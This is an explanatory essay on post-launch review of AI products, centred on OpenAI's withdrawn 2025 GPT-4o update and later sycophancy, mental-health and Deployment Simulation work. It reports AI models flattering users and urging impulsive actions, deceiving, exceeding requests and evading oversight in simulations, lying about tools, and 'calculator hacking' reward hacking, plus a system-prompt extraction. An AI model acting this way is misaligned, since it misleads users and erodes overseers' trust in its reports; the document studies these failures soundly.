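# Reviewing AI Products After Launch: How Companies Revisit Their Design Assumptions, and Whether It Works

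## What it means to review an AI product after launch

An AI product's design depends on the company's beliefs about who will use it, what those people will want, whether the test data resemble theirs, and what could go wrong. These beliefs are called design assumptions. Testing before release catches some of the false ones, but others are discovered only in real use, when the product may already have millions of users. Reviewing an AI product after launch means checking its design assumptions against evidence from use and changing the product where they turn out to be false.

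Inside companies, this work usually belongs to Responsible AI (RAI), the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to try to keep its AI products from causing harm. Much of it is routine monitoring, in which engineers track error rates, response times and complaint counts and step in when a number leaves its permitted range. In a reflexive review, people also ask whether the design assumptions and the measures were right. This matters because a product can meet all its targets while serving people very different from the ones its designers had in mind.

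### Monitoring, and the question behind it

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined monitoring broadly in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* as any type of measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They derived six categories of monitoring from these sources: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Each category comes with a question, such as whether the system continues to work as intended (functionality) or whether it promotes human flourishing (large-scale impacts).

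Most of the six categories take a standard for granted. Checking whether a product works "as intended" presupposes that the intention was sound, and checking compliance presupposes the rule. Only the last category comes close to questioning the intention itself, and practitioners still lack agreed measures for it, according to Rao and colleagues. Monitoring in this broad sense can supply the evidence for a reflexive review, but somebody still has to use that evidence to question the original plan.

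Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two scholars of how organisations learn, made much the same distinction in the 1970s. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error while keeping its present policies and objectives. In double-loop learning, it corrects the error by changing the policies and objectives themselves. The profile *Chris Argyris*, on the education site infed, quotes their comparison of single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns the heat on or off as the room cools or warms. Double-loop learning would involve asking why the thermostat was set to a particular temperature.

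*Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies the comparison to generative AI. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people rate answers, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This is single-loop correction because the goal stays the same. In the second loop, developers examine who gave the ratings, what expertise those people had, and whether the rating task measured what it was meant to measure.

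Argyris thought organisations so rarely get that far because people under pressure act to win and save face, and leave embarrassing facts unstated, even though they say they welcome open inquiry. On this account, double-loop learning is hardest where the stakes are highest, which is also where an organisation most needs it. The account is plausible, but according to the infed profile, Argyris or his associates did the great majority of the research behind it.

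Not every fault calls for a second loop, because reopening the whole design over each bug would leave little time to fix them. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) offers a workable test. Organisations tend to respond to an incident by adding another prohibition or guardrail, but it is better to ask whether the variables already in use can explain the failure. If they can, moving a threshold may be enough. If they cannot, the team's understanding of the situation is missing something that another guardrail will not supply.

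### Why anticipation is not enough

The word "reflexive" comes from responsible innovation, a field of research on how to steer new technologies towards what societies need. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published the field's best-known framework, which has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They wrote that reflexivity, for an institution, means "holding a mirror up to one's own activities, commitments and assumptions", knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and accepting that other people may frame the issue differently.

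Reviewing design assumptions is hard for a small company in a hurry. Innocenti (2025), in *Reflexivity and AI start-ups*, argues that in many start-ups no one on the team has the time, or even the opportunity, to see the whole product. He proposes that individuals can still start this reflection when they notice a conflict between their task and their wider responsibilities and tell their colleagues. This is a philosophical model rather than a finding about companies, but people cannot easily question assumptions when each of them knows only part of the design.

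Of the four dimensions, anticipation got most of the attention, with good reason. David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change by the time those effects are clear. Most work in responsible innovation responded to this dilemma by acting early and using foresight to make up for the missing knowledge. Mertens (2018), in *Liminal Innovation Practices*, objected that this approach does not suit clinical settings where experiment and routine use overlap. Veul and Krabbenborg (2024), in *Responsible retrospection*, then made this argument about software.

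Veul and Krabbenborg base their argument on where software runs. Part of a typical online product runs on servers its developers control, so they can change the product for every user at once, long after it has spread. In a survey they cite, 83% of 2,657 developers said they kept working on their products after release, and 96% of that group released an update at least once a week. Google launched its search engine in 1998 and added advertising and personalised results while people were already using it. Veul and Krabbenborg trace most of today's complaints about the search engine, such as those over privacy and filter bubbles, to changes made after launch. Anyone trying to foresee these problems in 1998 would have had to anticipate features that did not yet exist.

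So a developer can know the effects of a product and still be able to change it, which weakens Collingridge's dilemma. Veul and Krabbenborg argue that responsibility continues after release, without concluding that foresight is useless. Only early action prevents a harm altogether, and a product's purpose is easier to challenge before anyone depends on it. In *Responsibility in the era of digital innovation*, O'Reilly, McCarthy and Rowan (2026) reach a similar view from interviews with developers, IT ethicists and specialists in user participation. They say that responsibility is still thought of as an obligation that ends with release.

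Weekly updates show that companies can change their products, but not whether anyone revisits the reasons for a design. The argument is also weaker for AI models that other people download and run on their own machines, because the developer can't correct those copies from its own servers.

### The steps of a complete loop

A feedback loop carries evidence from a product's use to people who can change the product, its tests or its rules. A complete loop has six steps: record the assumption, collect a signal, interpret it, give someone authority to act, change the product, and check the change. Suppose an electricity supplier puts a support chatbot on its website and assumes that customers will ask it billing questions.

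Before launch, the team **records the assumption** together with a tripwire: if more than one conversation in twenty concerns something else, the team will revisit the assumption. The technique has a precedent in military planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, written for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) defined an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. An assumption is important if its negation would force significant changes in those operations or plans. A "signpost" is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption is becoming more, or less, vulnerable. They also observed that organisations rarely make their assumptions explicit. RAND's 2002 book on the method, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

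AI developers could keep such a record in existing documents such as model cards and system cards, which describe the intended uses and limits of a model or system. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. Without a record, a team has no basis for calling a result surprising. Participants in the NIST workshops were still asking whether anyone had established performance baselines.

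The supplier's dashboard shows that the chatbot closes 85% of conversations without a member of staff, above the target of 80%, but not what the conversations are about. To **collect a signal**, an analyst therefore reads a sample of 300 conversations from the company's production data (records of how people use a released product). In 45 of them, the customer cannot pay and wants to know when the power will go off. Several customers mention medical equipment at home.

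The company might have missed all this if it had relied on a pop-up survey, since workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore such surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Safety engineers have a more disciplined approach based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that this argument starts from the "world as imagined" and needs correction from the "world as observed". Engineers correct it by attaching indicators to particular claims in the argument, so that a bad reading, unlike a low general satisfaction score, shows which claim is in doubt.

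The supplier must then **interpret** the evidence. It could treat the 45 conversations as a wording problem and give the chatbot a kinder answer about late payment, or it could conclude that it was wrong about its users. The test from *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* favours the second reading, because the dashboard has a variable for closure but none for hardship. The 85% may include frightened customers who gave up, since that also closes a conversation. Veul and Krabbenborg point out that behaviour can misrepresent people's interests, as when somebody buys something because of an advertisement and regrets it. A company that skips interpretation can have the decisive evidence and still report success.

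**Someone needs the authority to act on what a review finds.** The analyst cannot assign staff. The product manager can rewrite the chatbot's answers, but only the head of customer service can put trained people on a hardship line, and that costs money. If nobody has connected these three people in advance, the finding circulates as a memo and the chatbot stays the same. The gap is common enough that participants in the NIST workshops complained of having no clear plan for handling anomalies found in monitoring. They also described commercial pressure to move fast and few incentives to worry about harm.

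**Changing the product.** Suppose the head of customer service does act. The chatbot now passes any mention of disconnection or medical equipment to a person, and the company counts problems solved instead of conversations closed. A rollback, which replaces a released version with an earlier one, would not have helped because the earlier version was built on the same mistaken belief. Rollbacks suit cases in which an update did the damage, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The company also has to change the written assumption. Argyris and Schön held that an organisation has not learned from an individual's discovery until the discovery enters the organisation's memory. Companies usually record it in a postmortem, a written account of what failed, why people missed it and what will change.

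**Checking the change.** A month later, the analyst reads another 300 conversations. Nearly all the customers in difficulty now reach the hardship line, but half of them hang up after a long wait. In making the change, the company had assumed without saying so that it had enough staff, and this assumption was false too. Without the second reading, it would have recorded the change as a success. Such checks can be slow because some effects take months to appear, and when a product changes every week, it is hard to tell which change caused which effect.

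### Who reviews, and on what evidence

A standing review group is a permanent body that examines products or decisions repeatedly, unlike a team formed for one incident. For public agencies, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends reviewing governance arrangements on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months, and requiring reviews of incidents, near misses and model updates. With a fixed schedule, nobody has to raise an alarm before a review takes place. However, a permanent group may only be able to advise, which is very different from being able to stop a release.

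Post-deployment evaluation measures a product's behaviour or effects after release, based on real use or data drawn from it. It complements offline evaluation, in which a team tests the product on a fixed set of inputs without live users. Offline tests are easy to repeat, but the people who choose the inputs may build their own assumptions into them. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get a new version while the others keep the old one, so the company can see how the new version affects the outcomes it thought to measure.

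Feedback loops can begin with a complaint button, a support ticket or a sample of conversations. Veul and Krabbenborg recommend keeping some of these channels open-ended, such as forums or regular meetings, so that people can raise problems the company never thought to look for.

Outside reporting covers what a company tells the public and what people outside the company find. A company may publish a transparency report, its own account of its AI governance, reviews and incidents. Outsiders may conduct an external audit of the product, and users and journalists find faults without any formal role. Some laws now also impose duties to monitor. Outsiders have the advantage of not sharing the company's assumptions, but they usually have far less data, and companies have little incentive to give them more.

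Companies arrange all this so differently that an organisation chart is a poor basis for comparison. Five questions work better:

1. What did the company assume?
2. What signal challenged the assumption?
3. Who could order a change?
4. What changed?
5. Did anyone check the result?

"Nobody", "nothing" and "the public record does not show it" are all valid answers. The last should be kept separate from the other two, because a company may have checked its fix thoroughly and never published the result.

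## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the AI model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Such updates were routine, and by its own count OpenAI had made five major ones to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. After the withdrawal, OpenAI published a detailed postmortem that lets outsiders follow the case day by day.

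### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In Friday's *Model Release Notes* entry, the company mentioned "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responded, which it thought would make the model feel more intuitive.

Over the next two days, staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, while users posted many examples of the chatbot's gushing on social media. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, recalled that when she asked for comments on an outline, the chatbot called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". More worryingly, OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy"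 for this tendency to please people at the expense of honesty.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing both the old and new prompts. If the extracts Goldman reported are genuine, OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. A new system prompt takes effect quickly because it requires no retraining, but OpenAI later acknowledged that it changes behaviour less than further training does.

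On Monday 28 April, OpenAI therefore began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer postmortem followed on Friday 2 May.

Because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, the company could start rolling back the update just three days after the full release. But it noticed the fault only after all users had the update. Its postmortem contains no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice in the meantime.

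### Approval as a training signal

The problem came from how OpenAI trains its chat models. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with a set of reward signals rather than human ratings alone. These signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on the relative weight of each signal.

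The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and included newer training data. OpenAI had tested these changes separately and found each beneficial. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has all the weight, training favours the honest answer. Once the user ratings have more than a third of the weight, training favours the flattering one. At 40%, for example, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72.

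OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called this explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which would have shown how much of the shift came from the thumbs data. Its two accounts also differ slightly. In the first statement, OpenAI described thumbs data as a regular part of how it teaches models, while in the postmortem it described the data as an additional signal introduced in this update.

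**The failed design assumption was that users' approval shows they are well served.** This is partly reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Someone who asks, after a quarrel at work, whether to resign on the spot may like an answer that encourages them to, and will probably rate it long before finding out whether it was good advice.

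OpenAI had relied on this belief before. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote in the release notes that experiments and feedback had shown that users "tend to prefer" the new version. It added that it could not say exactly how the answers differed, because measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

### Why the checks missed it

The update went through several kinds of check before launch. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. This was not for want of knowledge, since staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and researchers at the company were studying mirroring and emotional reliance. Their work had not yet become part of the launch process. (OpenAI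 has since developed Deployment Simulation, which checks its pre-launch predictions against real use.)

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users, such as getting dangerous instructions out of the model. With a sycophantic chatbot, the person at risk is often the ordinary user. OpenAI did test answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health. It also had some tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and risky new products, so a routine personality update was unlikely to qualify.

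The A/B test came closest to real use, but its result was the most misleading. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, the good result showed mainly that the training had worked, and OpenAI could not tell from it whether those ratings were a poor measure of success.

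The remaining check was by expert testers, experienced model designers who talk with each new version before launch. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". Some testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style.

OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' unease and two sets of favourable results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users in the A/B test, and later called this "the wrong call". Neither the offline tests nor the A/B test measured the change in the model's manner that troubled the testers, so the favourable results were not evidence against their concern. The decision was still understandable, because the testers had only a vague impression and no figures, and a company that stopped for every vague impression would release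 very little.

OpenAI has not said which person or group made the decision. The testers could evidently give advice but could not stop the launch.

### A published rule without a test

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already had a section telling them not to be sycophantic. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman it was "concerning" that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

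OpenAI accepted the substance of this criticism in its postmortem, acknowledging that the Model Spec discourages sycophancy and that stated goals need strong tests behind them. The breach is more serious than an ordinary gap in testing because OpenAI only had to ask, for each rule in its own document, which launch test would show that a model was breaking it, and did not need to foresee a new kind of harm.

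Such a test would have detected the problem but not fixed it. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher who has studied sycophancy, told Goldman that fully addressing it would take substantial changes in how companies develop and train models. Adler was more pessimistic, and warned that training a model not to flatter people may instead teach it to flatter them only when they won't notice. A model that learned this could do well on a sycophancy test, which matters for the later evidence.

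### The promises and the release notes

In the postmortem OpenAI promised a series of changes to its process. Outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Promise of 2 May 2025 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B results look good | Only the blocked launches that OpenAI makes public |
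| Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision | Nothing, unless OpenAI publishes what its testers said |
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve offline and A/B tests | The scores OpenAI publishes |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | The behaviour of released models, which anyone can compare with the public document |
| In some cases, let users opt in to an "alpha" test before launch | Whether OpenAI invited users to one |
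| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | The release notes |

The last promise is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has kept about half of it. It began well, announcing on 12 May 2025 a change as small as a new instruction about when GPT-4o should generate an image. On 6 June it announced that it had rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, that was less than a week old, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The next day's announcement, of an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode, included a "Known Limitations" section that warned of unexpected variations in tone and pitch.

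The warnings then largely disappeared. In the first five months of 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the style or personality of its default chat models, the kind of change that went wrong in April 2025. None of the five entries lists a known limitation. OpenAI also announced some changes late. On 10 January 2026, it reduced the time one of its models spends thinking about an answer because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also reduced the thinking time for a setting meant for longer reasoning. Both changes appear in the notes only under an entry dated 4 February, when OpenAI corrected the mistake.

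The release notes up to May 2026 contain no mention of an alpha phase, though OpenAI may have invited users to one in some other way.

### Whether GPT-5 flattered less

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, includes results from an offline sycophancy evaluation in which lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, while gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, scored 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at greater length, scored 0.040. OpenAI also examined a random sample of answers to real users in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

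These results are good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. The A/B figures matter most because in April the company had checked only whether users liked the model, and now it was also checking how the model treated them. OpenAI had also gone beyond changing the system prompt. It scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal, adding a check to the part of the process that had failed.

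OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o and published no score for the version it had withdrawn, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the new test would have caught the April update. OpenAI also did not say how far the scoring used in training overlaps with the scoring used in the test. If they overlap heavily, GPT-5 may partly have learned to produce what the scoring rewards, which is a version of the problem Adler described. OpenAI called the A/B results preliminary.

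OpenAI has continued to learn from user approval. GPT-5 has a router that decides which version of the model answers a question, and OpenAI continuously trains it on signals that include measured correctness and which responses users prefer. Using preferences seems sensible, since what people like is still information about them. The problem in April was that too little limited the influence of approval.

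### People in distress

OpenAI's second failed assumption was about what people use ChatGPT for. In the postmortem, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. It said this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and later that month it described the work in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 750,000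 of the 500 million weekly users it had reported in April.

OpenAI reported that poor responses in real traffic had fallen by an estimated 65% for severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot, compared with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. It counted a response as poor if it did not fully comply with the company's own detailed guides to good behaviour.

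Clinicians also rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. The two ranges use different baselines, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the clinicians' figures are more persuasive because they rest on professional judgement and not only on whether the model follows the company's guides. These figures are imprecise, since clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, and random choices between two options could produce about 50% agreement.

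OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the largest improvement, but this result also needs the most caution. AI models scored the two new tests, on which higher is better. Between the August and October versions, the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly. For the same reason, as OpenAI pointed out, the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations.

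The same table also shows how long OpenAI took to introduce the two tests. Neither existed when it released the August model as its new default, more than three months after recognising how many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. OpenAI ran the tests on that model afterwards. The delay was perhaps understandable, since such conversations are rare and hard to measure, but it was long for a company that can roll back a model in a day.

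Besides changing the model, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. It also revised the Model Spec to cover signs of delusion and respect for users' real-world relationships. In a later update, OpenAI described ways of recognising risk that emerges gradually, which a test of single answers would tend to miss.

### Why GPT-4o came back, and went

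OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had grown attached to the model and its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to newer models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. When it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it did not mention sycophancy, but said that newer models now offered what these users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand for the model if it counts free users, who did not have the option.

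In August 2025, OpenAI brought back a model that had scored almost three times worse for sycophancy than its replacement, because some users liked it. This resembles the April mistake, but I would not equate the two, because subscribers had to choose the older model from a menu. In April, everyone got the flattering version by default, and nothing in the release note indicated this.

### The launch that OpenAI stopped

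The best evidence on the promise to block launches came in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. It had also done worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within authorised limits and reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

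In April 2025, OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress. Seventeen months later, it cancelled a planned release partly because of deception, one of the behaviours it had promised to treat as a reason to block a launch. It did so at some commercial risk. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the decision came just before the company's developer event and that some users were promising to switch to a competitor.

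This does not show that the postmortem caused the decision. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI was by then under pressure over AI agents that had attacked outside organisations, and that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The case also does not test the hardest part of OpenAI's 2025 promise, which was to stop a launch when the scores look good and only the testers are uneasy. GPT-6.1 Astra had bad scores, which are relatively easy to act on. No public case shows OpenAI stopping a launch because of testers' unease alone, and there may never be one, because a company has little reason to announce that it held back a minor update.

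### Relying on the company's word

Almost all the evidence in this case comes from OpenAI, which wrote the account of what went wrong, chose the tests and baselines, and decided which results to publish. The evidence is still worth considering, since the postmortem contains admissions that a company mainly interested in its image would have left out. But the self-critical parts deserve more trust than the reassuring ones, because outsiders can't reproduce the reassuring results without the conversations and scoring methods behind them.

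Outside tests can give a rather different picture of a model than its developer does. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* called GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, the company's "most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows what people intend. Jackson reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute then found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, and it may still understand ordinary requests better than its predecessors did. OpenAI's claim and the institute's finding can both be true, but someone who read only the company's announcement would not have expected the institute's finding.

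Jackson concluded that governments, not companies, should decide whether such models are safe enough to release. The courts may supply evidence of ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable people sooner. According to OpenAI, a California court has coordinated mental-health cases involving the chatbot into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. Litigation can force a company to hand over internal documents, which might include what the uneasy testers wrote in April 2025.

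## OpenAI's check of pre-launch predictions against real use

A company's claims about a new model are easier to check if the company predicts before release how often the model will misbehave, then measures how often it does. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this, which the company calls Deployment Simulation. Researchers have the new model respond to real conversations that people had with an existing model, and use the share of bad answers as their forecast for real use.

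One of OpenAI's existing tests, Challenging Prompts, uses real conversations that earlier models handled badly, so its failure rates do not show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Deployment Simulation uses a random sample of real conversations, so its failure rate can be used as a direct estimate of the failure rate in use.

### How the simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with recent ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removes account identifiers and identifiable information. The researchers leave out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from business accounts, OpenAI staff and other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models.

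The researchers then cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if someone describes a holiday budget over several messages and then asks for the total in euros, the new model receives everything up to and including that request, but not the old model's answer to it. The researchers generate only this one reply because simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

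An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any worth tracking. They write fixed grading instructions for each category, and an AI grader checks the replies. If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 replies for harassment, the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000.

OpenAI can use the forecasts to help decide whether to release the model. If it does, the researchers run the same grader, with the same instructions, on real conversations with the new model. They compare the forecast and observed rates and look for important misbehaviour missing from their list.

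### What the researchers predicted for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. The 20 categories ranged from hate and help with violent crime to subtler faults, such as inventing the result of a web search.

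For the older models, the researchers made their "predictions" after the fact. GPT-5.4 is the better test because they registered their predictions before looking at the production data. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, around the time of release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised predictions came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

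The researchers first tested whether Deployment Simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common. They looked at categories whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, and for which Challenging Prompts also gave a prediction. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

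Those percentages are 12 and 7 correct out of 13 cases, spread over three releases. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt. Extremist answers were also so rare in real use that a few could change the rate a lot. The result favours the simulation, but 13 cases are too few to treat 92% as its usual accuracy.

The researchers measure an error by dividing the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller. If they predict 10 cases per 100,000 and observe 15, the error is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 times, the same as if they had predicted 15 and observed 10. A ratio suits rare events better than a difference because five extra cases per 100,000 matter far more when the forecast was 1 than when it was 300. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across the forecasts, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

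The GPT-5.4 results in Williams and colleagues show how widely the errors varied. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 times |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 times |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
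| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |

The method's best result was for lying about tools, where the researchers correctly predicted a threefold rise. The result for emotional reliance is more worrying. OpenAI already tested for it as standard, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that the model did better than its predecessors in long simulated conversations on mental health and related topics. In real use, the rate of replies encouraging unhealthy dependence was two and a half times that of GPT-5.2, and Deployment Simulation had not predicted this increase.

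The model may not have caused the whole rise. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also adjusts system prompts between releases, and people's reasons for using ChatGPT change.

The simulation came closer than the simplest forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one, in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score depends on how improbable the number of cases the researchers later counted would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Its results in the categories that changed more are somewhat encouraging, but a forecast of no change was bound to do badly there, and nobody knows before a release which categories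 will change a lot.

The simulation did better on average than Challenging Prompts. With the forecasts from March, the advantage could plausibly have been due to chance (p = 0.13), but with the revised forecasts it looked solid (p = 0.006). The team then found two mistakes in its comparison data, both of which had favored its own method. Correcting them weakened the result to p = 0.047. To their credit, Williams and colleagues published all three versions. They say that nobody should treat the result as confirmation, because the team had already seen the outcomes when it made the corrections.

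### What OpenAI did with the forecasts

OpenAI published early forecasts in the GPT-5.4 system card, as a pilot. For example, it estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. It expected fewer in practice because other safeguards would stop some, but the researchers later counted 63.

OpenAI used these forecasts mainly to check whether the new model was worse than the old one. It concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in bad behaviour, especially in the most concerning categories. Lying about tools then tripled, which may or may not contradict the card, because OpenAI gave no figure for what counts as very significant. It said only that it would have investigated further if the most safety-relevant categories had worsened more.

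If a company makes a forecast without setting a threshold, it can decide afterwards that any result was acceptable. OpenAI says that insights from Deployment Simulation have already informed its release decisions, but in its account of the method it doesn't name any release that it delayed or changed as a result.

### The discovery of calculator hacking

Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT sometimes used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what scores well in training instead of what its developers wanted.

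This habit is the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. Their automated audit found it when they had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 conversations. This is encouraging because the old conversations did not contain the habit, so old requests can reveal a new fault. But the researchers ran this test after GPT-5.1 was in use, so they can say only that the audit would have caught the problem before release, which is weaker evidence than catching it then.

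Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4 that was 21 times too low, even though they already knew about the behavior and had a grader for it. They accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

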